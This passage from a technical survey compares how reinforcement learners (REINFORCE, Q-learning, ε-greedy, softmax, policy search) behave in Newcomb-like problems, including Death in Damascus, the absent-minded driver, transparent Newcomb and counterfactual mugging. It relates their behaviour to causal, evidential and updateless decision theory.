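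Bell and colleagues tested whether softmax learners manage this in the asymmetric version. They set the temperature at step n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling, and ran each learner for 5,000 steps. They counted a run as having converged to the mixture if its final entry for Aleppo was at least 5.5, which separates the mixture (6.67) from always going to Aleppo (5). They used 20,000 runs for most cooling rates, but 510,000 for each of the more closely spaced rates between α = 0.5 and α = 0.55, to check whether a kink at 0.5 in the curve of success against α was real. The kink appeared reliably. When cooling was slow enough, the learner reliably reached the mixture.

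Fast cooling can fail when a few early deaths in Damascus leave that city's entry below 5. If the temperature is already low, the learner almost never returns to Damascus to correct the entry, and it keeps collecting 5 in Aleppo.

### A stable policy that repels learners

Bell and colleagues' Theorem 3 guarantees that a stable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. The proof assigns to each policy π the set of policies that take only the highest-valued actions under π. Continuity ensures that this set varies with π in the way Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires, so at least one policy belongs to its own set. That policy takes only the actions that are best under itself, so it is stable.

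Without continuity, a stable policy may not exist. Suppose Death always goes to the city that the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. Under any policy, the city that Death avoids is strictly better, but the agent goes there with probability at most 1/2, so no policy is stable. Choosing each city with equal probability is still optimal, with a return of 5. Bell and colleagues expect continuity in many realistic cases, since an environment that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour will respond continuously.

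Even where a stable policy exists, a learner that starts near it need not move towards it. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show how badly this can fail. It has three actions arranged in a circle, so that a₁ follows a₃, and the average reward of an action is

reward of aᵢ = π(aᵢ₊₁) + B × π(aᵢ)

The factor B is 4 × 13³ times the product of the three amounts by which the probabilities exceed ¼. If any probability is below ¼, B is zero. When all three probabilities are ⅓, B is about 5.1.

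The only stable policy is uniform mixing, where all three actions give the same reward. If the probabilities drift to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the rewards become about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The most probable action now gives the highest reward, so a learner that follows action values makes it even more probable.

According to Theorem 6, a learner's policy in this problem almost surely never converges if the learner tries every action infinitely often, updates all its entries at the same rate, and makes choices that become ever more sensitive to differences between entries, as a softmax learner's do when its temperature falls to zero. The theorem also assumes some randomness in the rewards, so that entries never tie exactly. It doesn't cover REINFORCE, but the expected REINFORCE update near uniform mixing also points away from uniform mixing, because it too rewards the most probable action most.

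Uniform mixing is nevertheless the best policy available. Averaging the rewards over the agent's own choices gives

V(π, π) = π(a₁)π(a₂) + π(a₂)π(a₃) + π(a₃)π(a₁) + B × Σp²

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The first three products add up to (1 − Σp²)/2, which is at most ⅓ and reaches that only at uniform mixing. In the last part, Σp² grows as the policy becomes less even, but B shrinks faster, so this part also peaks at uniform mixing. The value there is ⅓ + (4/3)(13/12)³, or about 2.03. At 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 it is about 1.98, and once any probability falls to ¼ it cannot exceed ⅓.

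The value declines along every straight line away from uniform mixing, so a learner that climbed the total gradient would reach uniform mixing from any starting policy. Both terms of the gradient are zero at this optimum, as they are in Death in Damascus. Close to the optimum, however, the direct term points away from it, while a much stronger response term points back. A learner that drops the response term therefore moves away from the best policy, even though that policy is stable.

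### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

In the next problem, the agent should avoid the stable policy. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each action with the same probability as the agent. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

Take any two different actions, such as rock and paper. The agent plays the winning one and the opponent the losing one exactly as often as the reverse, so each such pair of outcomes contributes 1 − 10 = −9 times the product of the two probabilities. Summing over the three pairs gives

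V(π, π) = −4.5(1 − Σp²)

Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, gives a general form of the same formula. Uniform mixing has Σp² = ⅓ and earns −3, the lowest value of any policy. Always playing the same action has Σp² = 1 and earns 0, the highest, because every round is a draw.

Uniform mixing is also the only stable policy. Against an opponent that mixes uniformly, every action has an expected return of −3. No fixed action is stable, because if the agent always plays rock, for example, so does the opponent, and paper would win. Moving a small probability δ from rock to paper adds δ to the return through the direct term, since paper beats the opponent's rock, but subtracts 10δ through the response term, since the opponent now sometimes plays paper against the agent's rock. The total change is −9δ, so a learner that follows the total gradient stays at rock, while one that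 follows only the direct term moves away. A bandit over whole policies would also choose a fixed action if its options included one.

A value learner cannot settle on rock, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that a slowly cooling softmax learner cannot settle on uniform mixing either. In five runs with a temperature of 1/log t, the probability of rock did not appear to converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, an ε-greedy learner played one action for a long spell and then switched to another, and the spells grew longer. They believe that even the share of rounds in which this learner plays rock never converges, but they could not prove either conjecture.

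In this problem, a learner earns more by failing to converge. With ε = 0.01, an ε-greedy policy has Σp² of about 0.98 and earns about −0.09 per round, whichever action it currently favours. It would earn −3 per round if it could settle on the stable policy.

### The same cycles in games

Game theorists have studied such cycles since the 1960s through *fictitious play*, a learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1951. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has played each action and plays a best reply to those frequencies. Bell and colleagues point out the parallel with their own setting. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If the opponent in a symmetric game uses the agent's own policy, that policy is stable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it.

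In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies always converge to an equilibrium, but the play itself need not settle. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors the players repeat one action once, the next three times, the next five times, and so on. After 900 rounds they have played the three actions 280, 300 and 320 times. The runs keep growing, but more slowly than the total number of rounds, so the frequencies approach one third each. This convergence can be slow in other games. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, but Wang refuted this with a game of ten actions per player in which it shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

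Outside zero-sum games, the frequencies themselves may cycle. Lloyd Shapley found the first example in 1964. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026), his example overturned a widespread belief that learning justified the use of Nash equilibrium.

Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved in 1995 that cycling is unavoidable in a family of games that includes loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Their result, which Viossat restates, concerns a continuous-time relative of fictitious play in a single large population. Each member faces the population's mixture, much as Bell and colleagues' agent faces its own. If losses outweigh wins, the mixture approaches a triangular cycle from every starting point except the equilibrium. With a loss of 10 and a win of 1, Viossat's formula puts the corners of the triangle at shares of about 90%, 9% and 1%. In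 fictitious play, this means that when the players change action, the action they have just been playing makes up about 90% of their history. Each run is then about nine times as long as all the play before it, so the frequencies never settle.

This result supports Bell and colleagues' conjecture but doesn't prove it. A player using fictitious play knows the payoffs and evaluates every action against the whole history, whereas an ε-greedy learner tracks only the average reward it received from each action. It mostly took each action while that action had the highest estimate and every round was a draw.

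*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies players who give more weight to recent rounds, as Q-learning does with a constant learning rate. Their play still cycles, but at a steady speed, so the frequencies of their actions do converge. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies would approach one third each, by symmetry. An observer who only counted actions could mistake this for uniform mixing, but the payoffs differ. Benaïm and colleagues show that such cycles earn close to 0, while uniform mixing earns −3.

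Storing the policy separately does not by itself let policy gradients avoid these cycles. The *replicator dynamic*, a close relative of the REINFORCE update, raises an action's probability when the action does better than average and lowers it when it does worse. Viossat reports that in this family of games the replicator dynamic also moves away from the mixed equilibrium and cycles between near-pure strategies. Biggar and Papadimitriou have since proved in general that a repeating sequence of play is stable under the replicator dynamic if and only if it is stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play. They also give an efficient test for this stability.

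### What long-run frequencies can look like

The frequencies of a policy's actions can converge even if the policy itself never does. For bandits in which the frequencies converge, Bell and colleagues' Theorems 7 to 9 restrict the values they can converge to. The theorems cover learners whose probability of taking a highest-valued action approaches 1, such as ε-greedy ones.

- Theorem 7: all the actions that keep a positive share of play must earn the same when the agent plays each of them all the time.
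- Theorem 8: if several actions keep a positive share, then for each of them some other action must do at least as well in the environment it brings about. Otherwise the learner could go on playing it forever.
- Theorem 9: suppose an action's share falls to zero even though the learner keeps trying it, and that nearly all these trials happen while the learner favours the actions that keep a positive share. Then either the action looks no better than those actions in at least one of the environments they bring about, or it earns less than they do when the agent plays it all the time.

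In symmetric Death in Damascus, the agent earns 0 whether it always chooses Damascus or always chooses Aleppo, so both cities can keep a positive share. In the asymmetric version, it earns 5 by always going to Aleppo and 0 by always staying in Damascus, so by Theorem 7 only one city can keep a positive share. Theorem 9 rules out Damascus, which leaves Aleppo with a share of 1.

Suppose the learner's entries are plain averages and it currently favours Aleppo, earning about 5. Its rare visits to Damascus earn about 10 each, which raises Damascus's average until it exceeds Aleppo's. The learner then favours Damascus, Death follows, and the next visit or two earn nothing, which makes Aleppo the favourite again. Visits to Damascus earn 0 about as often as they earn 10, so Damascus accounts for only about 2ε of all rounds. As ε falls, the average return approaches 5, below the 6.67 the mixture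 would earn.

The same mechanism can make the learner one-box for longer and longer stretches in the Newcomb bandit. Each time it switches to two-boxing, it finds the opaque box empty, receives 5 and soon switches back, so the share of rounds in which it one-boxes can approach 1 even though its policy never converges. A learner that starts out favouring two-boxing may never come to one-box in most rounds, because it then gets almost no reward when it tries one-boxing.

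## The absent-minded driver: when ordinary policy gradients count the response

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, something outside the agent responds to its policy, and REINFORCE omits that response. In the absent-minded driver problem, the agent itself responds, by making the same choice a second time. Because both choices appear in the agent's own record, the ordinary policy gradient equals the total gradient.

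*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his late drive home. He must take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. This is a case of *imperfect recall*, in which an agent loses information it once had. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* links the problem to Newcomblike problems and notes that the two decisions correlate only because the driver's memory is imperfect.

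The driver's policy is a single number p, the probability of continuing at any exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = ⅔, where the value is 4/3. Both deterministic policies do worse, since always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0. Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average, more than either.

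The puzzle arises once he is on the road. Suppose he planned never to exit, the better of the two deterministic plans. When he comes to an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2, twice the plan's value. The conflict remains if he can randomize. If he continues with probability p = ⅔, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. Holding that belief fixed, he does best to choose p = ⅓ for this exit and any later one. The only plan he would not revise in this way is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

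Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who can change only his present action and expects to follow the plan at any later exit. With p = ⅔, exiting is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. They prove that optimal plans always pass this test, although they consider neither way of reasoning universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ, but no paradox results.

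### What the driver learns from experience

A learner that makes the trip every night can record each decision with the reward that eventually followed, and average these rewards for each action. Such averages are called Monte Carlo action values. Each drive includes one decision at the first exit and, on average, p decisions at the second. The averages are therefore

- exit: 4p/(1 + p)
- continue: (4 − 2p)/(1 + p)

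The two averages are equal at p = ⅔, both 8/5, the figure that Piccione and Rubinstein obtained by reasoning. Continuing has the higher average when p is below ⅔, and exiting does when p is above it, so a learner that gradually shifts probability towards the action with the higher average approaches the optimal policy.

REINFORCE does the same. At the first exit, continuing earns 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, which the driver reaches with probability p, continuing earns 3 less. Weighting the second difference by p and adding it to the first gives 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, the slope of the policy's true value. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows that the proof of the policy-gradient formula does not require the agent's observations to determine what happens next, which is why hidden information does no harm here.

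Suppose instead that the driver controls only the first exit, and a separate program that has copied his policy decides at the second. If he continues with probability p and the program with probability p′, the expected return is 4p − 3pp′. Since p′ = p, the gradient has a direct term of 4 − 3p and a response term of −3p. REINFORCE's gradient estimate now includes only the first decision, so it follows the direct term. That term is always positive, so the driver ends up always continuing, for a return of 1. The road is the same, but the choice at the second exit is now part of the environment's transitions, which REINFORCE treats as fixed.

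Q-learning goes wrong even when its data include both decisions. When the driver continues past the first exit, Q-learning *bootstraps*, meaning it uses its current estimate for the exit he reaches next instead of waiting for the final reward. The two exits look the same to him, so that estimate mixes the second exit, where he could get home at once, with the first, where he could not. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) derives what Q-learning converges to under a fixed policy when several states look alike. Applied to the driver, without discounting, its equations give the last column below.

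| Chance of continuing | Value of the policy | Exit, either method | Continue, Monte Carlo | Continue, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| ½ | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| ⅔ | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.89 | 1.16 | 1.47 |

Q-learning's two action values are equal at p = ⅓ instead of ⅔. A learner that settled there would earn 1, the same as if it never exited. But an ε-greedy learner could not settle on a mixture, as in Death in Damascus.

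Singh and colleagues also showed how much a policy without memory can gain from randomising. In their example, two states look alike, and the action that earns R in one earns −R in the other. The best deterministic policy earns R once and −R on every later step, while choosing between the two actions with equal probability earns zero on average. A companion paper by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that Monte Carlo action values, computed for each observation, give the first-order effect of any small change of policy on the average reward. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts probability towards the action with the highest value. Later experience agreed with the theory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that basic Q-learning often does badly when states are hidden, while methods oriented more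 towards total reward often do very well.

### Beliefs under which causal reasoning finds the slope

The learner's averages agree with the driver's reasoning as a special case of a theorem. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, consider any finite decision problem in which an agent may forget. They group the decision points that the agent cannot tell apart into *information sets*, so the driver's two exits belong to one set.

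To evaluate an action there, the agent needs a belief about where it is. *Generalized thirding* gives each decision point a probability proportional to how often the policy reaches it, so the driver assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" assign probability ⅓ to the outcome with one waking.

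Causal decision theory then evaluates an action as a change at the present decision point only, with the policy left as it is everywhere else. Tewolde and colleagues show that the slope of the ex ante value as an action becomes more probable equals

(expected number of visits to the information set) × (causal expected utility of the action)

For the driver, the first factor is 1 + p and the second is the Monte Carlo average, so the slopes are 4p for exiting and 4 − 2p for continuing. Raising the probability of continuing lowers the probability of exiting by the same amount, so the net slope is the difference between the two, which is again 4 − 6p.

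A policy is therefore ratifiable for a causal agent with these beliefs if and only if it is a first-order stationary point (a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point) of the ex ante value, meaning that no small permitted change of policy raises that value to first order. Ratifiability depended only on the direct term in the Newcomb bandit, but under imperfect recall it depends on the total gradient, so the optimal policy is always among the ratifiable ones.

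Evidential decision theory needs a different belief. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence that it chooses the same way at every visit to the information set. Tewolde and colleagues pair the theory with *generalized double halving*, which conditions only on the information set being visited at least once, not on how often. Every drive passes at least one exit, so the driver learns nothing by finding himself at one. He values each p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and again chooses ⅔.

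A policy passes the evidential test if its behaviour at each information set maximises the ex ante value, given its behaviour at all the others. Every optimal policy passes this test, and every policy that passes it also passes the causal one, but neither converse holds. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 5 only if it goes left at its first visit to an information set, right at its second, and then picks X. Always going straight on earns 0, and deviating at a single visit never earns the 5, so this policy passes the causal test and has zero gradient. It fails the evidential test because going left or right with equal probability at every visit would earn 5/4.

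### Crediting the predictor's sample

The same calculation applies to a predictor that works by simulation. Suppose the predictor in the Newcomb bandit samples one action from the agent's policy and fills the opaque box if that action is one-boxing. The box is then full with probability p, as before. Suppose also that the agent cannot tell the simulated choice from the real one, and that its learning algorithm records both, each followed by the final payoff.

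One-boxing in the simulation raises the payoff by 10, and one-boxing in reality lowers it by 5. REINFORCE adds the two effects, so its slope is +5 instead of −5, and the agent learns to one-box. The predictor responds to the policy as it did before, but its response now depends on a simulated decision to which REINFORCE assigns credit.

Q-learning still two-boxes. After the simulated choice it receives no reward and updates towards its current estimate of the next choice's value. That estimate is the same whether the box is full or empty, because the next choice looks the same in both cases. Both actions therefore get equal credit for the simulated choice, and only the real choice favours two-boxing. Averaged over the two choices, the estimated value of two-boxing is 2.5 higher than that of one-boxing under every policy.

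*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes a small change to Q-learning that fixes this. The learner chooses among *options*, each a fixed probability distribution over actions, and keeps the chosen option until its observation changes. The update rule is otherwise standard. In the main example, an agent walks down a corridor whose positions all look alike. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a reward at the far end makes up for the penalties of the whole walk. Over 1,000 runs per corridor length, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while the committed version quickly learned to walk to the end.

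For the driver, committing means using one value of p for the whole trip. If the options include p = ⅔, the highest entry converges to 4/3, the true value of that policy. If the only options were always exiting and always continuing, the learner would continue and earn 1. In the Newcomb bandit with a recorded simulation, the agent would use the same option for the simulated and the real choice, so the box would always be full when the agent committed to pure one-boxing, and one-boxing would earn more. Committing thus makes Q-learning compare policies, at least within a single observation.

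Eberhard and colleagues prove convergence to the best memoryless policy if the environment is *rewire-robust*. Roughly, this means that the best policy stays the same if the agent enters a group of states that look alike to it through a different one of the usual entry points. The driver's problem meets this condition because he always enters at the first exit. Some condition of this kind is probably necessary, since Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-complete in general.

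### Predictors that run no simulation

Many predictors do not simulate anyone. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer investigate how far an agent facing such a predictor can still reason as though it might be a simulation. They describe a predictor by a dependence function F, which gives the probability of each prediction under each policy the agent could have.

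Some functions F can be reproduced exactly by sampling the agent's actions. A predictor that expects one-boxing with probability p² is equivalent to one that samples two actions and expects one-boxing only if both are one-boxing. In another of their examples, a twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when the agent cooperates with probability p. This is equivalent to running three simulations of the agent, then doing what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Such a model exists exactly when F is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities (here p and 1 − p) that can be written with no negative coefficients. This excludes √(0.8p + 0.1), for example. But if F is continuous, models with enough samples approximate it arbitrarily closely, and their optimal policies approach those of the original problem as the number of samples grows.

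If F is differentiable, the agent's model doesn't need to include simulations. Cooper and colleagues weight the agent's credence that it is the predictor by how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in policy. The policies that causal decision theory endorses under these beliefs are again exactly the first-order stationary points of the ex ante value, so they include the optimal policy.

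The construction fails when the prediction can change discontinuously. Cooper and colleagues give a problem with a discontinuous F whose only optimal policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to situations that cannot occur.

These results justify a policy to an agent that already knows F, but they are not enough for a learner. The weights in the last construction come from the slope of F, which REINFORCE lacks. If the predictor draws no sample, or runs a simulation but doesn't reveal the result, the training record contains no second decision to credit, and someone has to model or measure the predictor's response instead.

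### Where the total gradient leads to the worse outcome

Even a learner with the correct total gradient may end up at a poor policy. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against a copy of itself. Both receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is

2p² + (1 − p)²

The slope is 6p − 2, which is zero at p = ⅓, where the payoff is at its minimum of ⅔. A learner that starts above ⅓ moves to p = 1 and earns 2, while one that starts below ⅓ moves to p = 0 and earns 1. No small change from p = 0 improves the payoff, because an occasional choice of A is usually paired with B. As in Death in Damascus, the direct and response terms are equal, so leaving out the response term would only slow the learner down.

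A similar trap arises in the example of the twin who seems to run three simulations. Cooper and colleagues have the agent play a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who decides twice, without remembering the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Causal decision theory with simulation beliefs endorses three policies. The optimal one is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which earns about 2.19. Never cooperating earns about 2.08, and cooperating with probability about 0.36 is the worst policy of all. A gradient learner that starts below 0.36 ends up never cooperating.

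Evaluating whole policies avoids the trap in the coordination game. An evidential agent also avoids it if both players have the same observation, because it compares p = 0 directly with p = 1. Committed Q-learning finds p = 1 too, if that is among its options. All this depends on having a single information set. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent that makes two different choices in turn and forgets the first before making the second. If the choices must match, the inferior matching pair is stable, because changing either choice alone makes things worse. The evidential test then accepts this pair as well. The problem is no longer rewire-robust, because the best second choice depends on the first.

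No efficient method can avoid every such trap, unless widely held assumptions about computation are false. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard, even for problems with a single information set and at most three moves in a row. Stationary points are easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that approximate ones can be found in polynomial time if the required precision is moderate.

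*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 61 problems, including some in which an agent cannot tell whether it is in a test simulation or the real world. A commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum when it finishes did so only on tiny problems. Projected gradient methods, which follow the total gradient while keeping the probabilities valid, found stationary points of much larger problems. *Regret matching* was usually orders of magnitude faster than the gradient methods, and it reached values at least as high and often higher. It keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, according to the gradient, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. All these methods had the full decision tree and could compute exact gradients, whereas a learner would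 have to estimate them from its own trials.

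## Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging: is policy search updateless?

Evidential and updateless decision theory both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a learner that one-boxes could be following either. Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging distinguish the two theories. In both problems, the agent observes something before it acts, and the action that the best policy requires then looks like a pure loss. An evidential agent updates on the observation and refuses the loss, while an updateless agent accepts the loss.

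### Transparent Newcomb

In this version, the agent can see into both boxes. Keep the payoffs of 10 and 5, and let p be the probability that the policy takes only the large box when that box is full. The predictor fills it with probability p. If the agent finds it empty, it takes both boxes and gets 5. If the agent finds it full, taking it alone pays 10 and taking both pays 15. Playing p while the predictor responds to p′ earns

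V(p, p′) = p′(15 − 5p) + 5(1 − p′) = 5 + 10p′ − 5pp′

Including the predictor's response, the policy is worth 5 + 10p − 5p², which rises from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. The gradient has a direct term, −5p, and a response term, 10 − 5p. Their sum is 10(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1, so a learner that follows the total gradient learns to leave the extra 5.

REINFORCE learns to take both boxes. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the expected update to θ is −5p²(1 − p). This has one more factor of p than in the ordinary Newcomb bandit, because the learner faces the choice only when the box is full, and the box is full less often as the learner takes both boxes more often. So p shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√n over n episodes instead of 1/n, but it still tends to zero, and the return tends to 5.

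When the large box is visibly full, Q-learning's value is 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing under every policy. Mixing data from several policies therefore cannot make one-boxing look better, although it could in the opaque version. In that version, a predictor that foresees the action itself was also enough to make Q-learning one-box. Here, such a predictor doesn't help unless it is so accurate that the agent never gets to take both boxes when the large one is full.

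### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the second problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that is asked to pay knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

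As a learning task, let Omega ask for 1 on heads and give 10 on tails, and let p be the probability of paying. Then

V(p, p′) = −½p + 5p′

The direct term is −0.5, the response term is +5, and the policy's expected value is 4.5p. REINFORCE learns to refuse because tails episodes contain no decision, so their rewards never enter its estimate, and in heads episodes paying earns −1 while refusing earns 0. Q-learning learns the same two values and also refuses. The payment and the prize never occur in the same episode, so tracking what follows each action cannot connect them.

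A finite-difference learner can find that paying more often raises the average return by comparing deployments. The average returns of policies with p = 0.55 and p = 0.45 differ by 0.45, and after about 800 episodes under each policy, that difference is twice its standard error. A bandit that chooses among whole policies records an average return of 4.5 for always paying and 0 for never paying.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a recent attempt to make updateless reasoning more practical, splits the effect of an act in a similar way. It separates causal effects on the future from "retrocausal" effects on the past and "acausal" effects on other branches of events. The causal effects correspond to the direct term. In transparent Newcomb, the response term is retrocausal in this sense, since the predictor filled the box before the agent acted. In counterfactual mugging it is acausal, since the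 prize belongs to the branch where the coin landed the other way. (The post also has a fourth group of terms, for an earlier self's expectation that the later one will choose badly.)

A learner that follows only the direct term can still learn to pay if the problem gives it a way to commit. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay when Omega asks, but would agree to beforehand. The causal agent would commit before Omega scans it to make the prediction. After the scan, it wouldn't commit even if it hadn't yet learned how the coin landed, because the commitment could no longer affect the prediction.

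REINFORCE behaves like the causal agent. Suppose each episode opens with an extra action, "commit to paying". If Omega bases its prediction on that action, committing earns 4.5 on average and declining earns 0, so REINFORCE learns to commit. If Omega made its prediction from the policy before the episode began, committing lowers the average reward by ½ without affecting the prediction, so REINFORCE learns not to commit.

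Repetition can have a similar effect, as it did in Newcomb's problem. If Omega predicts that the agent will repeat what it did when last asked, paying costs 1 now and earns 10 on every tails until the next heads. Paying is then best if the discount factor is above 2/11. Nesov excluded this by stipulating that the agent will never meet Omega again.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai set out the theory later the same year in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program S. Its input X contains all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is its decision. S evaluates each possible Y by working out what would follow if it returned Y on X. Every program that runs S on X would then receive Y, and every program logically equivalent to S would also return Y on X. S regards the universe as a program that contains S. It doesn't know which program that is, so it assigns probabilities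 to several and returns the output with the highest expected utility over them.

Wei Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program with two equally weighted runs. In the heads run, the agent loses $100 if its program S outputs "pay" on the input "heads". In the tails run, Omega's prediction routine examines S, and the agent receives $10,000 if the routine predicts that S("heads") would be "pay". When S receives the input "heads", it still considers the tails run, because its output on "heads" affects both runs. It examines the prediction routine and pays if it judges the routine accurate enough.

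An updateless agent still uses evidence. Another of Wei Dai's examples has an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it leaves the urn, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the right colour. The best function from past draws to predictions gives red a probability of 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayesian updating would. Wei Dai adds that the agent could approximate this function by generating random functions from histories to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best, which is a policy search.

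The first version of the theory chose the output for each input separately. Wei Dai soon noticed that this could make the agent fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone shows the agent a coin toss and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. A simulation determines what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. An agent following the first version may take $10 whichever way the coin lands, depending on what it expects its other choice to be.

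The second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a calculation that comes before any input. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where E ranges over the possible ways the world could unfold, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The algorithm stores the best mapping, f*, and returns f*(X) when input X arrives.

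As MacDermott and colleagues cautioned, choosing a policy is not enough if the agent chooses it after the observation. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a sequence of choices. The agent can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence about hidden facts. Both versions evaluate future reward given the history so far, so an agent that has seen a full box takes both boxes, because it already knows the contents.

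### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

A search that maximises V(π, π) evaluates policies ex ante, as UDT 1.1 does. The frequencies of different episodes in training take the place of the updateless agent's prior probabilities.

In a variant from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, the better policy depends on those frequencies. "No-mega" gives 10 to agents that would refuse Omega. If a share q of the episodes involve No-mega and the rest involve Omega, always paying earns 4.5(1 − q) and never paying earns 10q, so paying is better only when q is below 9/29, or about 31%. A total-gradient search would find whichever policy is better for the q in its training. REINFORCE would learn to refuse for any q below 1, because the direct term, −½(1 − q), is then negative.

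An updateless agent's prior can also give weight to events that never happen, whereas such events have zero frequency in training. Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic, so that the agent loses the toss in practically every world. Suppose the coin lands heads in every training episode. Always paying then earns −1 and never paying earns 0, so even an exhaustive search over policies learns to refuse. An updateless agent whose prior gives each side a probability of ½ still pays. The search and the agent diverge in the same way if a designer removes the tails episodes from the training data because they contain no decisions. Policy search is therefore updateless only about what varies between its episodes, since it has in effect updated on everything that stays the same.

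The two also differ in how they learn about the predictor. Wei Dai's program examines Omega's code and uses a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to infer what its own output implies about Omega's output. The post leaves the design of this subroutine as an open problem. A total-gradient search doesn't need the subroutine because it measures the returns of different policies. But it needs many episodes and an Omega that responds anew to each deployed policy, whereas the updateless agent can act correctly even if it meets Omega only once.

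A gradient method also differs from UDT 1.1 in that it searches locally, improving its current policy, whereas UDT 1.1 finds the best of all mappings. In the example with $10 and $20, a learner that starts with a low enough probability of choosing $20 settles on $10 for both sides of the coin, just as it could settle on the worse option in the coordination game against a copy. A gradient learner is therefore closer to the first version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent adjusts its choice on each input given what it expects to choose on the others.

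A predictor with a threshold can make local search fail. Suppose it fills the transparent box only if the policy would one-box with probability 0.95 or more. Below that threshold the box is always empty and every policy earns 5, so a finite-difference learner that starts at p = ½ measures a slope of zero and does not move. A policy at the threshold earns 15 − 5 × 0.95 = 10.25. A global search would find this policy if it were among the candidates, and UDT 1.1 would choose it.

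### What training optimises and what the agent computes

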